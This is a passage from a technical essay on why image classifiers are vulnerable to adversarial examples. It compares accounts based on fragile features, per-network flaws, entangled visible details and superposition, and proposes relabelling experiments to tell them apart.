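| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the random-target networks should have done no better than chance on the constructed images. The fixed-target networks should have done worse than chance, since any robust features they had learned would point to the wrong class. On ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine animal classes, they did about twice as well as chance. On CIFAR-10 they beat chance by only a few points, so the evidence for entanglement is weaker there.

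The constructed images may contain more fragile features than intended. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images made in the same way. Its accuracy was 84.5% on clean images but only 2.0% under a PGD attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks had a $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10, so most of them exploited features that retrained networks share rather than isolated flaws. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features contain fragile, useful ones, which fits Springer and colleagues' account. But if the test images also contain fragile patterns, the networks in the table could have recognised those directly, which would make the above-chance results less surprising.

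*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also supports the link with visible content. Averaging the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image revealed recognisable shapes, in one case a frog. The parts of a perturbation with such features fooled networks more effectively than the other parts, even when they were smaller. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one network, so the recognisable shapes fit Crawford and colleagues' distinction between shared features and individual flaws.

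An attack on salient content may also destroy the fragile details entangled with it. Repainting a dog's nose, for example, changes both its shape and its texture. A relabelling test could then succeed through either, and it would be impossible to tell which from the accuracy alone. Training against the attack would penalise reliance on both, so the network would have less reason to fall back on the fragile details of that region, though it could still use those elsewhere in the picture.

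### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, locate the weakness in how a network stores its features. A layer with $n$ neurons can represent more than $n$ features if most of them are absent from any one image. This is superposition. Each feature $i$ is a direction $\vec f_i$ in the space of activations, and with more features than neurons, some directions must overlap. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$, it also produces a false signal for feature $j$:

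$$a_i \,\langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle$$

The network can learn a negative bias that suppresses small false signals, but an attacker can add many of them together. Suppose each feature's overlap with the target is 0.05 and the bias removes any signal up to 0.3. One feature with an activation of 2 produces a false signal of 0.1, which the bias removes. Raising 100 such features by 0.1 each produces a total of 0.5, which is too large for the bias to remove. The changes to the image would look like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except this overlap.

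Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the superposition, and interference between features was about twice as strong in the ordinary network they examined as in its robust counterpart. The one exception to the trend was that vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the amount of overlap is not the only thing that matters.

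Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations down into a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions of ResNet-18, as expected if robust networks use less superposition. In the last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did (351 compared with 126), while a one-step attack increased the number by only 2%. These measurements are indirect, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes.

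They explain the relabelling results by suggesting that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. A new network could learn from those combinations because their parts also occur in clean images. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't include a relabelling test. The explanation would presumably hold across architectures only if different networks learned similar features that interfered in similar ways.

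### What the accounts predict for a salient-feature attack

The accounts overlap, since a network can have both individual flaws and entangled features in superposition. But they lead to different predictions for an attack that changes a few salient features by any amount. None of the experiments above tested the predictions in the last column.

| Source of the weakness | Relabelling test on the salient changes | Effect of training on the attack |
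|---|---|---|
| Fragile predictive features | Succeeds if the attack changes features that predict the class | Less reliance on the features it changes, but others may remain fragile |
| Flaws of one network | Fails, and the changes rarely fool retrained networks | Repairs some flaws without necessarily changing the features used |
| Fragile details of visible objects | Succeeds, perhaps through visible content as well | Less reliance on fragile details in the attacked region |
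| Interference | Succeeds if the changes activate useful features | Little effect on interference that the attack doesn't use |

The difference between limiting pixels and limiting activations matters especially for interference. An attack confined to a few features can't combine a hundred small false signals, but if activations have no upper limit, one large activation can be enough. In the example above, a single feature with an activation of 10 produces the same false signal of 0.5. The classifier could defend against this by capping or rescaling that activation, but it would still be vulnerable to an attack that raises many features slightly. Under a tight limit on activations, a salient-feature attack would mostly have to change the target's own evidence, and interference would matter less.

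Two relabelling tests would help to separate these possibilities. One is to run the salient-feature attack on an ordinary network and relabel the resulting images, which would show whether the attack's changes carry class information. Before the relabelling, people would have to remove the images that now show the target class. Changes in random places would again serve as a control.

To find out what a network has learned from salient-feature training, the tester should instead attack the *trained* network with small dense changes, relabel those images, and train a new network on them normally. If the new network does well on clean images, especially with fixed targets, the attacked network relies at least partly on patterns that predict the class and break under small dense changes. Repeating this with an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one would provide the necessary comparison, preferably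 with perturbations of several sizes, because weak attacks find more individual flaws. For Crawford and colleagues' measure, the other networks in the ensemble would need the same salient-feature training from different random starts. Ordinary networks might not share the attacked network's features, and using them could make a predictive pattern look like a flaw.
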